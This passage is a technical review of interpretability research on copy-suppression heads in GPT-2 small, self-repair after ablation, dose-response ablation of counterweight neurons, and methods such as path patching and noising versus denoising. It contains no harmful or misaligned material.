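The first test measures how head 10.7 changes each token's logit when it attends to that token. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by the output of the first MLP, because GPT-2 small relies on that output more than on the original encoding to identify tokens. They multiplied this output by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The result is a square table, with about 50,000 rows and columns, that shows how attending to each token affects the logit of every token. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit.

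For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5%.

This test assumes that the head attends to only one position and that the position holds information about only one token. Neither assumption is true of real text, so the researchers also took cases from OpenWebText in which the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most, close to the figure from the weights.

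Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The head also suppresses tokens related to the one it attends to. In 42% of cases the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first, and in nine out of ten of those cases the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". Related tokens have similar vectors, but McDougall and colleagues found the similarity too weak to fully explain why the head suppresses them.

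### Testing where the head looks

The second test does the same for attention. If the model is about to predict "love", head 10.7 should attend to "love" more than to any other token. The test used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a pure prediction of that token, and compared it with keys made from the first MLP's output for each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

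GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits, so a head that only matched identical tokens might also pass the test. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the first MLP's output on both sides. This output represents a token in the text rather than one the model predicts. The match was much weaker than in the original test. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, shows the opposite pattern, matching more strongly in the second test than in the first.

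On real text, though, the idealised vectors account for only part of the attention. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's keys to the part that identifies the token, its attention to important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Reducing the query to the predicted token's unembedding direction also lowered attention in many cases. The head therefore uses something else in the query, which they haven't identified. They had long believed that the prediction itself was the main input, and found out otherwise only when they intervened on it.

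### Keeping only copy suppression

The third test measures how much of the head's behaviour the mechanism covers. Instead of removing the head, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression, in two ways:

- They restricted where the head can read from. At each position, they kept only what the head moved from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
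- They restricted what the head can write. From each remaining token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit.

They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The baseline was a mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

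effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

With both restrictions, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. With only the first it explained 95.2%, and with only the second 81.1%, so most of the loss came from limiting what the head can write. On the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

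The figure depends heavily on the measure and on how strictly one defines copy suppression:

| Version of the test | Share of 10.7's effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions, average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions, average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention computed only from each token's own predicted strength, KL divergence | 25% |
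| The same, with related tokens included and an adjustment fitted for every token | 61% |

The 45% is low partly because the KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability. If the head shifts the logit of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, the loss changes noticeably but the KL divergence barely changes.

The last two rows test the second step of the mechanism more directly. The original ablation keeps the head's real attention pattern and only removes tokens that the model isn't predicting. The stricter version recomputes the pattern from the model's predictions and doesn't restrict what the head writes, and it recovers only 25%. Including related tokens and fitting an adjustment raises this to 61%. Most of the worst remaining failures involve capitalised words, which suggests that the reconstruction misses some real copy suppression.

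Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on the same test, so a high score is not very distinctive, although head 10.7 scored highest. There is strong evidence that 10.7 lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, but the explanation of why it attends to them is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, copy suppression will occur.

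### Two routes with opposite signs

On the IOI task, copy suppression gives a name mover such as 9.9 at least two routes to the output. Its output raises the logit for "Mary" directly. Because 10.7 attends to names the model is already predicting, the same output also makes 10.7 attend to "Mary" and lower that logit. Ablating 9.9 therefore removes both the direct increase and much of the suppression.

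The real graph has more routes than the three-node example:

| Route from 9.9 to the logit of "Mary" | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| Directly | Raises it |
| Through 10.7 | Lowers it |
| Through 11.10 | Lowers it |
| Through 10.7 and then 11.10 | Raises it |

The last route is positive because 10.7 weakens the prediction, leaving less for 11.10 to suppress. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that 11.10's response to the name movers nearly quadrupled once 10.7 could no longer react. Of the two negative heads, only 11.10 can respond to name mover 10.0, because 10.7 is in the same layer as 10.0.

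To test the link between the name movers and the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with its value on a sentence with unrelated names. They then measured how much more each negative head attended to "Mary" than to "John". The difference was 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. A head that lowers both names' logits about equally has almost no effect on the logit difference, so without the name movers' input the negative heads largely stop opposing the correct answer.

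They also added larger and larger copies of 9.9's output to the queries of the negative heads, which made both attend more to "Mary". Adding only the part of 9.9's output along the unembedding vector for "Mary" had the same effect, so the prediction itself does increase the negative heads' attention to that name. But when they broke down 10.7's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John", the part of the name movers' output along that vector contributed slightly less than the rest of their output.

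Nearly equal attention doesn't fully explain the knockout experiment, because it predicts a contribution near zero from 10.7, whereas Wang and colleagues saw the contribution turn positive. Inputs other than the name movers may also matter. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traced 11.10's attention to several components and found a strong contribution from head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads. But 8.6 can't be producing 11.10's preference for "Mary" alone, because the preference vanished when McDougall and colleagues cut the name movers' input, even though the signal from 8.6 was still present.

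### How much of the self-repair comes from the negative heads

The suppression that disappears with the name movers accounts for part of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues observed. To measure that part, McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and recorded every downstream head's direct contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). A head's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes:

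share = (y − x) / sum of (y − x) over all downstream heads

A head can account for a large share of the repair without ever supporting "Mary". If a negative head's contribution went from −2 to −0.5, it would add 1.5 to the repair while still opposing "Mary".

The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the compensation, which is different from the share of the lost logit difference that they restored. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of their contribution to copy suppression, because these heads' preference for "Mary" depends on the name movers. According to the paper's text, the ablation covered all three name movers, but according to the graph's caption, it covered only those in layer 9. If the caption is right, head 10.0 was not ablated and could itself have responded to the ablation.

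When a name mover copies "Mary", the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues also found this pattern in the weights by computing how each name mover's output matches the queries of later heads for 141 common names. After a name mover is ablated, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes counteract the ablation.

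The signal that inhibits the backup heads is still unclear. Removing the "Mary" direction from the change in their input made little difference to most of them, so they seem to respond to some other part of what the name movers write. The 39% therefore belongs to the better understood part of the self-repair, but even there the signal is only partly identified.

### Why the head helps on ordinary text

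Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small worse at the IOI task, yet it lowers the model's average loss on ordinary text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than a confident correct one lowers it.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that the earlier components give 90% probability to repeating a token that is really correct 60% of the time. The average loss is

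0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 2.30 = 0.98

If a negative head lowers that token's logit until its probability is 60%, the average loss becomes

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67

The head made the prediction worse in most cases, because the repeated token was usually right, but it still lowered the average loss by about a third. IOI sentences contain only cases in which repeating a name is correct, so suppression only makes the prediction worse there, and the head looks like a defect.

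Wang and colleagues had speculated that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions in this way. McDougall and colleagues found some support for the idea by measuring calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Most attention heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, but 10.7 reduces overconfidence more clearly than any other head. (One sentence in their appendix reverses the direction, apparently by mistake.) They caution that better calibration may be a by-product of stopping naive repetition rather than the reason training produced the head.

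Head 10.7 lowers the loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it. Other heads also have mixed effects, and most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

The same behaviour appears on other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the negative heads also push against the correct token when a sequence of random tokens repeats, where the right answer is always to continue the copy. McDougall and colleagues compared heads from several models on this task and on IOI, and head 10.7 had the highest suppression score on both. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) similarly finds that heads that seem to favour true facts over false statements in a prompt suppress copying in general, and that strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

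It is unclear how far the details carry over to other models. In GPT-2 medium, the attention test identified two of the three heads that most oppose the right name on IOI. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head there that may lower the wrong name instead. McDougall and colleagues also saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of models trained without dropout, but found no other head that showed it as cleanly as 10.7.

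## How common offsetting components are, and why training might produce them

In many models besides GPT-2 small, later components compensate for part of what an ablation removes. Researchers disagree about why. The later components might be responding to the damage, or they might normally counteract the ablated component and stop when it is removed. In the second case, offsetting is part of how the intact model works.

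### The Hydra effect and self-repair on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues reported the first evidence from a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated a whole attention layer on prompts that call for a fact, a later layer often contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token the model currently ranks highest.

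Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead. In their main experiment they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They measured self-repair on the logit of the correct next token:

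self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct contribution.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, in models of several sizes and families, but the amount varied widely. When one head in Pythia-410M was ablated, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens. On others, they restored more than the head had contributed, so ablating it improved the prediction. Another head, 20.14, had large direct effects on many tokens, but these didn't predict how much ablating it would hurt the model's performance. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

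Part of it doesn't require any component to respond. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scaling factor, S, that reflects the stream's size. If a head pushes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it shrinks the stream. The factor falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. When nothing else changes,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

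Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 rather than −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Pythia's last layer isolates this effect because its heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after them. They tested one head there, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Resampling ablation shrank the residual stream on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them. Rescaling affects the logit difference less, because it multiplies only the difference between the two logits. At the IOI average of 3.56, the same 2% would add 0.07.

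Another part comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Certain MLP neurons erase some of an earlier head's output, and erase less when that head is removed. These neurons behave like the suppressor N in the three-node example. Only a few of them matter on any one prompt, and they differ between prompts, so an average over many prompts could easily miss them.

### Ablation as a dose

An ablation compares a component's normal output with a single replacement, so it can't show whether a later component switches on only when the signal disappears or varies with the signal's strength throughout. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu therefore reduced the signal in steps.

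One study asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the study calls the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect.

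The dose λ describes how much of the core's normal signal is left:

activation = midpoint + λ × (normal value − partner's value) / 2

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, the formula becomes 3 + 2λ. When λ is 1, the neuron stays at 5. When λ is 0, it moves to the midpoint of 3, which favours neither answer. When λ is −1, it takes the false statement's value of 1.

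Every ordinary ablation also applies a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Zero ablation of this neuron is a dose of −1.5 for the true statement, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. For the false statement it is a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the original signal. Resampling from an even mix of true and false statements leaves the signal roughly unchanged half the time and reverses it the other half. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this variation in dose explains part of the apparent noise in self-repair. That is plausible, but they derived it from their model and didn't rerun Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

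With the core held at each dose, they measured how much later units contributed to the score. A unit here is a single neuron or a single direction in what a head or MLP writes, and its contribution E is the score lost when the unit takes the value it has on the partner statement. A positive E means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

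E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A unit is a relay if its γ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if its γ is negative.

One counterweight is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of the Gemma model. On true statements, its fitted line is

E(λ) = −0.33 − 0.73λ

In the intact model (λ = 1) this gives −1.06, so the neuron opposes the right answer. At λ = 0 the opposition shrinks to −0.33. At λ = −1 the core points to the wrong answer, so the neuron, which still writes against the core, supports the right one with +0.40. The measured values were −1.42 at λ = 1 and +0.47 at λ = −1, so the line reproduces the pattern but understates the opposition in the intact model by a quarter.

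### How well the dose law holds

The test covered 81 units downstream of a core. In 68 of them, γ differed reliably from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The abstract describes all 68 as following the law, but a unit only needed a reliable slope to count, not a straight-line response. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

To test whether a straight line describes the responses, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then measured the responses at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variation in the new measurements. But the new doses lay between the old ones, where any smooth curve does well. Connecting neighbouring measurements predicted the new values better than the fitted line did, and a gentle curve did better still.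 Below −1, the responses level off. The straight line is therefore a good approximation, but only within the range the core normally covers.

The weights partly predict the size of γ, which tends to be larger when the vector the core writes more closely matches the weights a unit uses to read the stream. The rank correlations are between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't predict the sign of γ, so an analyst could use it to shortlist units that probably respond to a component, but would still have to intervene to tell counterweights from relays.

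Normalisation can't explain these results. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the units checked, and rescaling can't turn opposition into support. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, because swapping in a partner's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting a head does.

The study covers only one task with a one-word answer, and only units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence of how common counterweights are in these models overall.

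### Reaction or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is not a reaction at all. On their view, the later components oppose the core in the intact model, and the ablation releases that opposition. The two views make different predictions:

| Change to the earlier signal | If later components react to damage | If they follow the signal all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker | No response until the loss passes some threshold | A slight response |
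| Much weaker | A response that starts at the threshold | A response in proportion to the loss |
| Stronger than normal | No response | More opposition |

The responses at intermediate doses fit the right-hand column, at least for the units tested. When McDougall and colleagues amplified the output of name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the model's negative heads attended more to "Mary", which also fits that column.

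"Opposition" is a misleading word for some of these components, however. In the three-node example, let the dose scale the earlier component, so that M = 3λ. The suppressor and the backup then follow these lines:

N = 0 − 2.7λ

R = 2.7 − 2.7λ

They have the same slope and differ only in the "own" term, which makes the backup's contribution zero in the intact model. A backup head can therefore fit the dose law without writing against the right answer, as long as the earlier component suppresses it gradually. The law excludes only a backup that does not respond to small changes and then switches on under larger ones.

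Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on the IOI task with 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names trade places. The core was the pair of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads from the published circuit were in later layers and could respond:

| Head | Role given in the paper | γ | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative head | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup head | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup head | −0.084 | Yes |
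| 11.6 | Backup head | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative head | −0.035 | No, curved response |
| 11.9 | Backup head | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup head | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup head | −0.012 | No reliable response |
| 10.1 | Backup head | −0.004 | No reliable response |

Head 10.7 has the largest slope, seven times the next largest. Head 11.10 also responds linearly once head 10.7 can no longer react. Five of the seven backup heads respond gradually, as the standing view predicts, but all of them do so weakly.

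Heads 10.1 and 10.6 fit neither view well. Wang and colleagues counted them as backups because they contributed noticeably once all three name movers were removed, yet here they barely respond. The third name mover, 10.0, can't explain the difference, because it is in the same layer as these two heads and they don't receive its output. The method may explain it, since Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' output with an average and measured direct effects. When Ahmad and colleagues measured the heads' contributions against a different reference value, all ten slopes became reliable, although the lines then predicted new doses less well.

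The definition of a backup head also makes it less surprising that every slope is negative. Backup heads are heads that contribute more after a knockout, so they almost have to have negative slopes. This doesn't apply to head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues identified in the intact model.

The law may also explain why head 10.7 began to support "Mary" once Wang and colleagues had knocked out the name movers. Replacing the name movers with an average is a dose near zero, where only the "own" term remains. The support from 10.7 would have to come from information that reaches it by another route.

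There is a strong case that head 10.7 and the neurons with the steepest slopes have a standing response, but a weaker one that standing responses explain self-repair in general. A component that ignores the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would violate the law, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out such components. Conditional co-ablation, which removes the main components first and then looks for others that have become important, could find both these components and ones with a standing response.

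### Signed contributions across 18 models

Counterweights are a subset of the components that write against a prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured all of these components in 18 models, six of his own and twelve from other developers, which range from 124 million to seven billion parameters. He split each model into single MLP neurons and single attention-head channels, and calculated how much each directly adds to or subtracts from the predicted token's logit.

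His main figure is that the contributions against the predicted token are, at the median, seven times the net contribution, which is what remains after subtracting them from the supporting ones. If the net is 10, for example, the opposing contributions subtract 70 and the supporting ones add 80. The introduction and the definitions use this comparison, but the abstract says seven times "the mass carrying it", which sounds as if the opposing contributions outweigh the supporting ones seven to one. In that case the total would be strongly negative and the model would hardly predict the token. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* repeats the abstract's wording.

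Components that support the prediction nearly balance those that oppose it, so the prediction depends on a small difference between two large totals. The number of components that matter therefore depends heavily on whether opposing contributions are allowed to cancel. In a model that Oskin trained using the GPT-2 small architecture, the 53 largest contributions reach 90% of the net total. If contributions are added up regardless of sign, reaching 90% of the total takes 23,971 components, about half of the model.

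Oskin attributes the opposing contributions to maintenance of the residual stream rather than to a competing circuit. A fixed linear map of each layer's input accounts for about three quarters of what a typical layer adds to the stream, whatever token the model is about to predict. He thinks this linear part keeps the stream organised so that many kinds of information can share it, and that its effects on any particular logit are mostly incidental and cancel.

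He tested the idea on pairs of positions in a text that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. If some components specialized in blocking the losing token, the contributions against it should be larger, relative to those for it, than they are for other tokens. But in GPT-2 small, the contributions against the losing token totalled 0.86 times the contributions for it, compared with 0.88 for another plausible token. Removing the eight components with the strongest negative contributions raised the losing token's logit by 1.6 and the other token's by 1.8. Results were similar in the other five models he tested this way.

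This is good evidence that most opposing contributions don't target a particular token, but it isn't evidence against specialised suppressors. GPT-2 small has one, head 10.7, and still shows no excess. The figures are medians over a hundred pairs, so a head that matters a lot on a small share of predictions hardly changes them.

Treating the 53 largest supporting contributions as the prediction and the rest as cancelling out is also partly a choice. In the same model, the opposing contributions total about 20 times the net and the supporting ones about 21 times, so those 53 make up only around 4% of all support. Oskin does back the choice with ablations, in which removing a few dozen of the top contributors often changes the prediction and removing the same number at random rarely does.

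Ablation still reveals a component whose contribution is offset by another of opposite sign, unless later components compensate for its removal. Oskin also found some evidence of such compensation. When he removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors from his model, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Some of the shortfall may come from normalisation, because he used the raw logit for this comparison.

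### What training could gain from it

Hedging is the best-supported explanation for head 10.7. The training signal for a token's logit is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the token was right and 0 if not). In the earlier example, a token is given 90% probability but is right only 60% of the time, so the average signal is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and training pushes the logit down through any component that can detect the situation.

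The required correction can be large. Suppose the example's two tokens would be equally likely without the earlier components. A probability of 90% corresponds to a logit difference of 2.20, and 60% to one of 0.41. To bring the probability down from 90% to 60%, a suppressor has to remove 1.79, or 81% of the original difference. Ablating the earlier components would then lower the logit difference by only 0.41, less than a fifth of their direct contribution. Ordinary training pressure could produce this much masking without any numerical coincidence.

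But training could also reduce overconfidence by weakening the overconfident components, so hedging alone doesn't explain why it leaves them strong and adds a suppressor. This may be because heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 might each contribute about the right amount alone but too much together, and only a later head can read their sum. None of these studies tests that idea. Ahmad and colleagues also didn't measure whether their counterweights improve calibration, so extending the hedging explanation from head 10.7 to those neurons is a guess.

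Rushing and Nanda prefer a more general account, the iterative inference hypothesis, though they call it speculative. On this hypothesis, each layer slightly improves the prediction. If an ablation leaves a larger error in the residual stream, later layers make a larger correction, so self-repair is a side effect. Patrawala and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that layers tend to reduce the effect of the layer just before them. The hypothesis would explain why self-repair is so widespread, but it doesn't explain as well why particular components would specialise in opposing others.

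Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as a possible cause, can't be necessary for self-repair, because self-repair also occurs throughout the Pythia family and in Chinchilla 7B, which were all trained without dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same model with and without dropout.

Researchers have also described MLP neurons with opposing roles. Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2 models contain suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular groups of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which reduce the model's confidence. Entropy neurons fit the hedging explanation well. Suppression neurons show that opposition isn't limited to attention heads, but their existence doesn't explain why training produces them.

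Ahmad and colleagues found the same offsetting components in versions of their four models that had only been pretrained, so training to predict text is enough to produce them without instruction tuning.

Chance probably explains much of the cancellation Oskin measured. In his models, the contributions for and against a random vocabulary token almost exactly balance. The opposition to a losing token is spread over about as many components as it would be if each contribution kept its size but had a random sign. Many small, unrelated contributions would produce this pattern without any training pressure to cancel.

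The counterweights are unlikely to be due to chance. If the signs of the slopes were random, about half of the 68 units with reliable slopes would be relays, but only 16 are. These units aren't a representative sample, but the researchers picked them by vocabulary, without looking at how they responded. Counterweights also appeared in four model families that different companies trained separately.

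The argument that exact cancellation has measure zero assumes that parameters are drawn at random, which doesn't fit counterweights if they aren't coincidences. But nothing here suggests that training favors complete cancellation. Hedging would remove a component's whole contribution only if the component carried no information about the right answer, and training would probably not preserve such a component. The measured offsets are also usually partial. In three of the four models that judged statements, the responding units restored 6% to 11% of the lost verdict, and 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. An analyst should therefore expect ablation to understate many components by a modest amount and a few, such as the name movers, by a great deal.

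## Measuring a component whose direct and downstream effects have opposite signs

An analyst has to measure each component in more than one way to find the components whose effects an ablation understates. A sensible order is the total effect, then the direct effect, then a comparison of noising with denoising. Each measurement holds different parts of the model fixed, so it can reveal a cancellation that the others miss.

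### The signed total effect

An ordinary ablation, which holds no later component fixed, measures a component's total effect. It takes one run of the model per component and prompt, plus the runs that supply the replacement values. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for single neurons in a large model. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run.

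The analyst should keep the sign of each effect. Ranking components by absolute effect size would still find the suppressor N from the three-node example, but it wouldn't show that N opposes the answer.

It also helps to store the result for each prompt and check these values as well as the average, because a signed average can hide a component that matters. Sometimes the cancellation is useful because it removes effects that nobody is studying. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. If half of the prompts ask which is smaller instead, a component that merely favours common words will help as often as it hurts, and its average effect will be near zero.

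Researchers often estimate total effects in large models with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score. It covers every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass. But Kramár and colleagues found that it can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. In the three-node example, ablating M has a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect through N of +2.7, so the true total is −0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is −3 + 2.997 = −0.003, a hundredth of the true value.

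Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking N's layer gives an estimate of −3 for M. In a 12-layer model, the average would be about 0.28, close to the true 0.3. GradDrop therefore corrects the estimate of the total effect, but an analyst has to look at the separate estimates for each blocked layer to see that M's direct effect is ten times larger.

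### The direct effect

Logit attribution is the way to measure a direct effect that takes the least compute. You take what the component wrote to the residual stream, divide it by the scaling factor from the intact run, and calculate how much the result adds to the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". To compare this with an ablation, you subtract what the replacement value would have added. The method holds all later components and the final normalisation fixed, and it gives a direct effect of 3 for M. A single run of the model is enough to measure every component.

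A large ratio of direct effect to total effect, ignoring signs, is a simple warning of cancellation. M's ratio is 10. Among the components that had any direct effect, Kramár and colleagues found a median ratio of 0.77, but two of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Logit attribution can't detect this kind of cancellation, which could occur if an early head fed both a name mover and a negative head without writing to the logits directly.

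Path patching can, because it measures the effect of one component on another. Wang and colleagues' procedure takes four runs for a sender, such as 9.9, and a receiver, such as the query of 10.7:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store all activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with unrelated names and store those activations too.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from step 2 and all other heads frozen at their values from step 1. Let the MLPs and normalisations respond, and store the input that the receiver would get.
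4. Run the original sentence once more with that input to the receiver, and let everything after the receiver respond. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the path.

To measure a direct effect on the output, you choose the final residual stream as the receiver. The strict definition of a direct effect also requires freezing the MLPs in step 3.

In the three-node example, patching only the path from M to N raises the logit difference by 2.7, and patching only M's direct path lowers it by 3. These changes add up to the total effect of −0.3, though in a real network the sum may not be exact. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend path patching for cases like this. Ordinary patching can't distinguish a component that acts only through another from one that acts directly while the other boosts or cancels its signal.

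An analyst can reuse the first two runs for every pair of heads, and the third for every receiver of the same sender. But each of the 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small needs its own fourth run for every pair of sentences, so it makes sense to test only the components the analyst already suspects.

Even a path patch can mix routes of opposite sign. If head 9.9 is the sender and head 10.7 the receiver, the result includes both 10.7's direct effect on the output and 11.10's response to 10.7. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise the method to any set of paths. They redraw the graph so that each path starts from its own copy of the input, then set some copies to the clean prompt and the others to the corrupted prompt.

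*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) isolates one complete path by passing along only the change that each component on it causes in the next. The number of such paths grows exponentially with the model's depth, so the method searches backwards from the output and abandons any partial path with a small effect. But if a component receives two large inputs of opposite sign, they may cancel and leave its output small enough for the search to drop both.

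### Noising, denoising and their difference

The third comparison uses the same component but changes the rest of the run. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising measure different quantities, and that the difference between them is an interaction. Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted prompt and Y for the score. Four runs are enough to calculate everything:

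| Run | Prompt | Prompt that supplies M's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(a) |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(a′) |

Noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

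Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction (INT):

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT.

These names come from mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through a given variable. Here the treatment is the change of prompt, and "indirect" means "through this component". The NIE therefore includes both what M writes to the output and how later components respond. It is M's total effect with the sign reversed, so a positive value means that M helps the right answer. The paper's "pure direct effect" is the effect of everything that bypasses M, not of M's own write to the logits. Judea Pearl, who introduced the NIE in 2001, used the name for what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the PIE, so it is worth checking which direction of patching a paper uses.

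The interaction arises because the residual stream carries information around every component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this route the bypass, and for an attention head it includes the other heads in the same layer. Patching M leaves the bypass unchanged, so the bypass carries information from the clean prompt during noising and from the corrupted prompt during denoising. Later components read the sum of M's output and the bypass. If their response to M depends on the bypass, M's effect will differ between noising and denoising.

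Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove how large the interaction can be. Let δ_M be the difference in M's output between the two prompts, δ_B the difference in the bypass, and H the average curvature of the score as a function of the stream. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

The interaction is zero if either difference is zero. It is also zero if the downstream map is affine, at least over the range that the four runs span, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. More generally, it is zero whenever the effects of M and the bypass are additive.

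That condition often holds in transformers built with Tracr, which compiles short programs into weights and keeps each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. Success on circuit discovery benchmarks that use these models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in a trained model.

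### An interaction of zero doesn't rule out cancellation

In the three-node example, suppose M is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and N always writes −0.9M. Pasting M's clean value into the corrupted run makes N write −2.7, so the score rises from 0 to only 0.3. Noising M lowers the clean score from 0.3 to 0. The NIE and the PIE are therefore both 0.3, and the interaction is zero. Only the direct effect, which is 3, shows how much M itself contributes to the score.

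Now suppose N can act only when the name it suppresses is in the prompt, and the corrupted prompt doesn't contain that name. When you paste M's value of 3 into the corrupted run, N stays inactive and the score rises to 3. Noising still gives 0.3, so the interaction is 0.3 − 3 = −2.7, which is what N contributes on the clean prompt.

| Measure of M | What it holds fixed | Extra runs per prompt pair | N always responds | N needs the name in the text |
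|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising (NIE) | The clean prompt | One per component | 0.3 | 0.3 |
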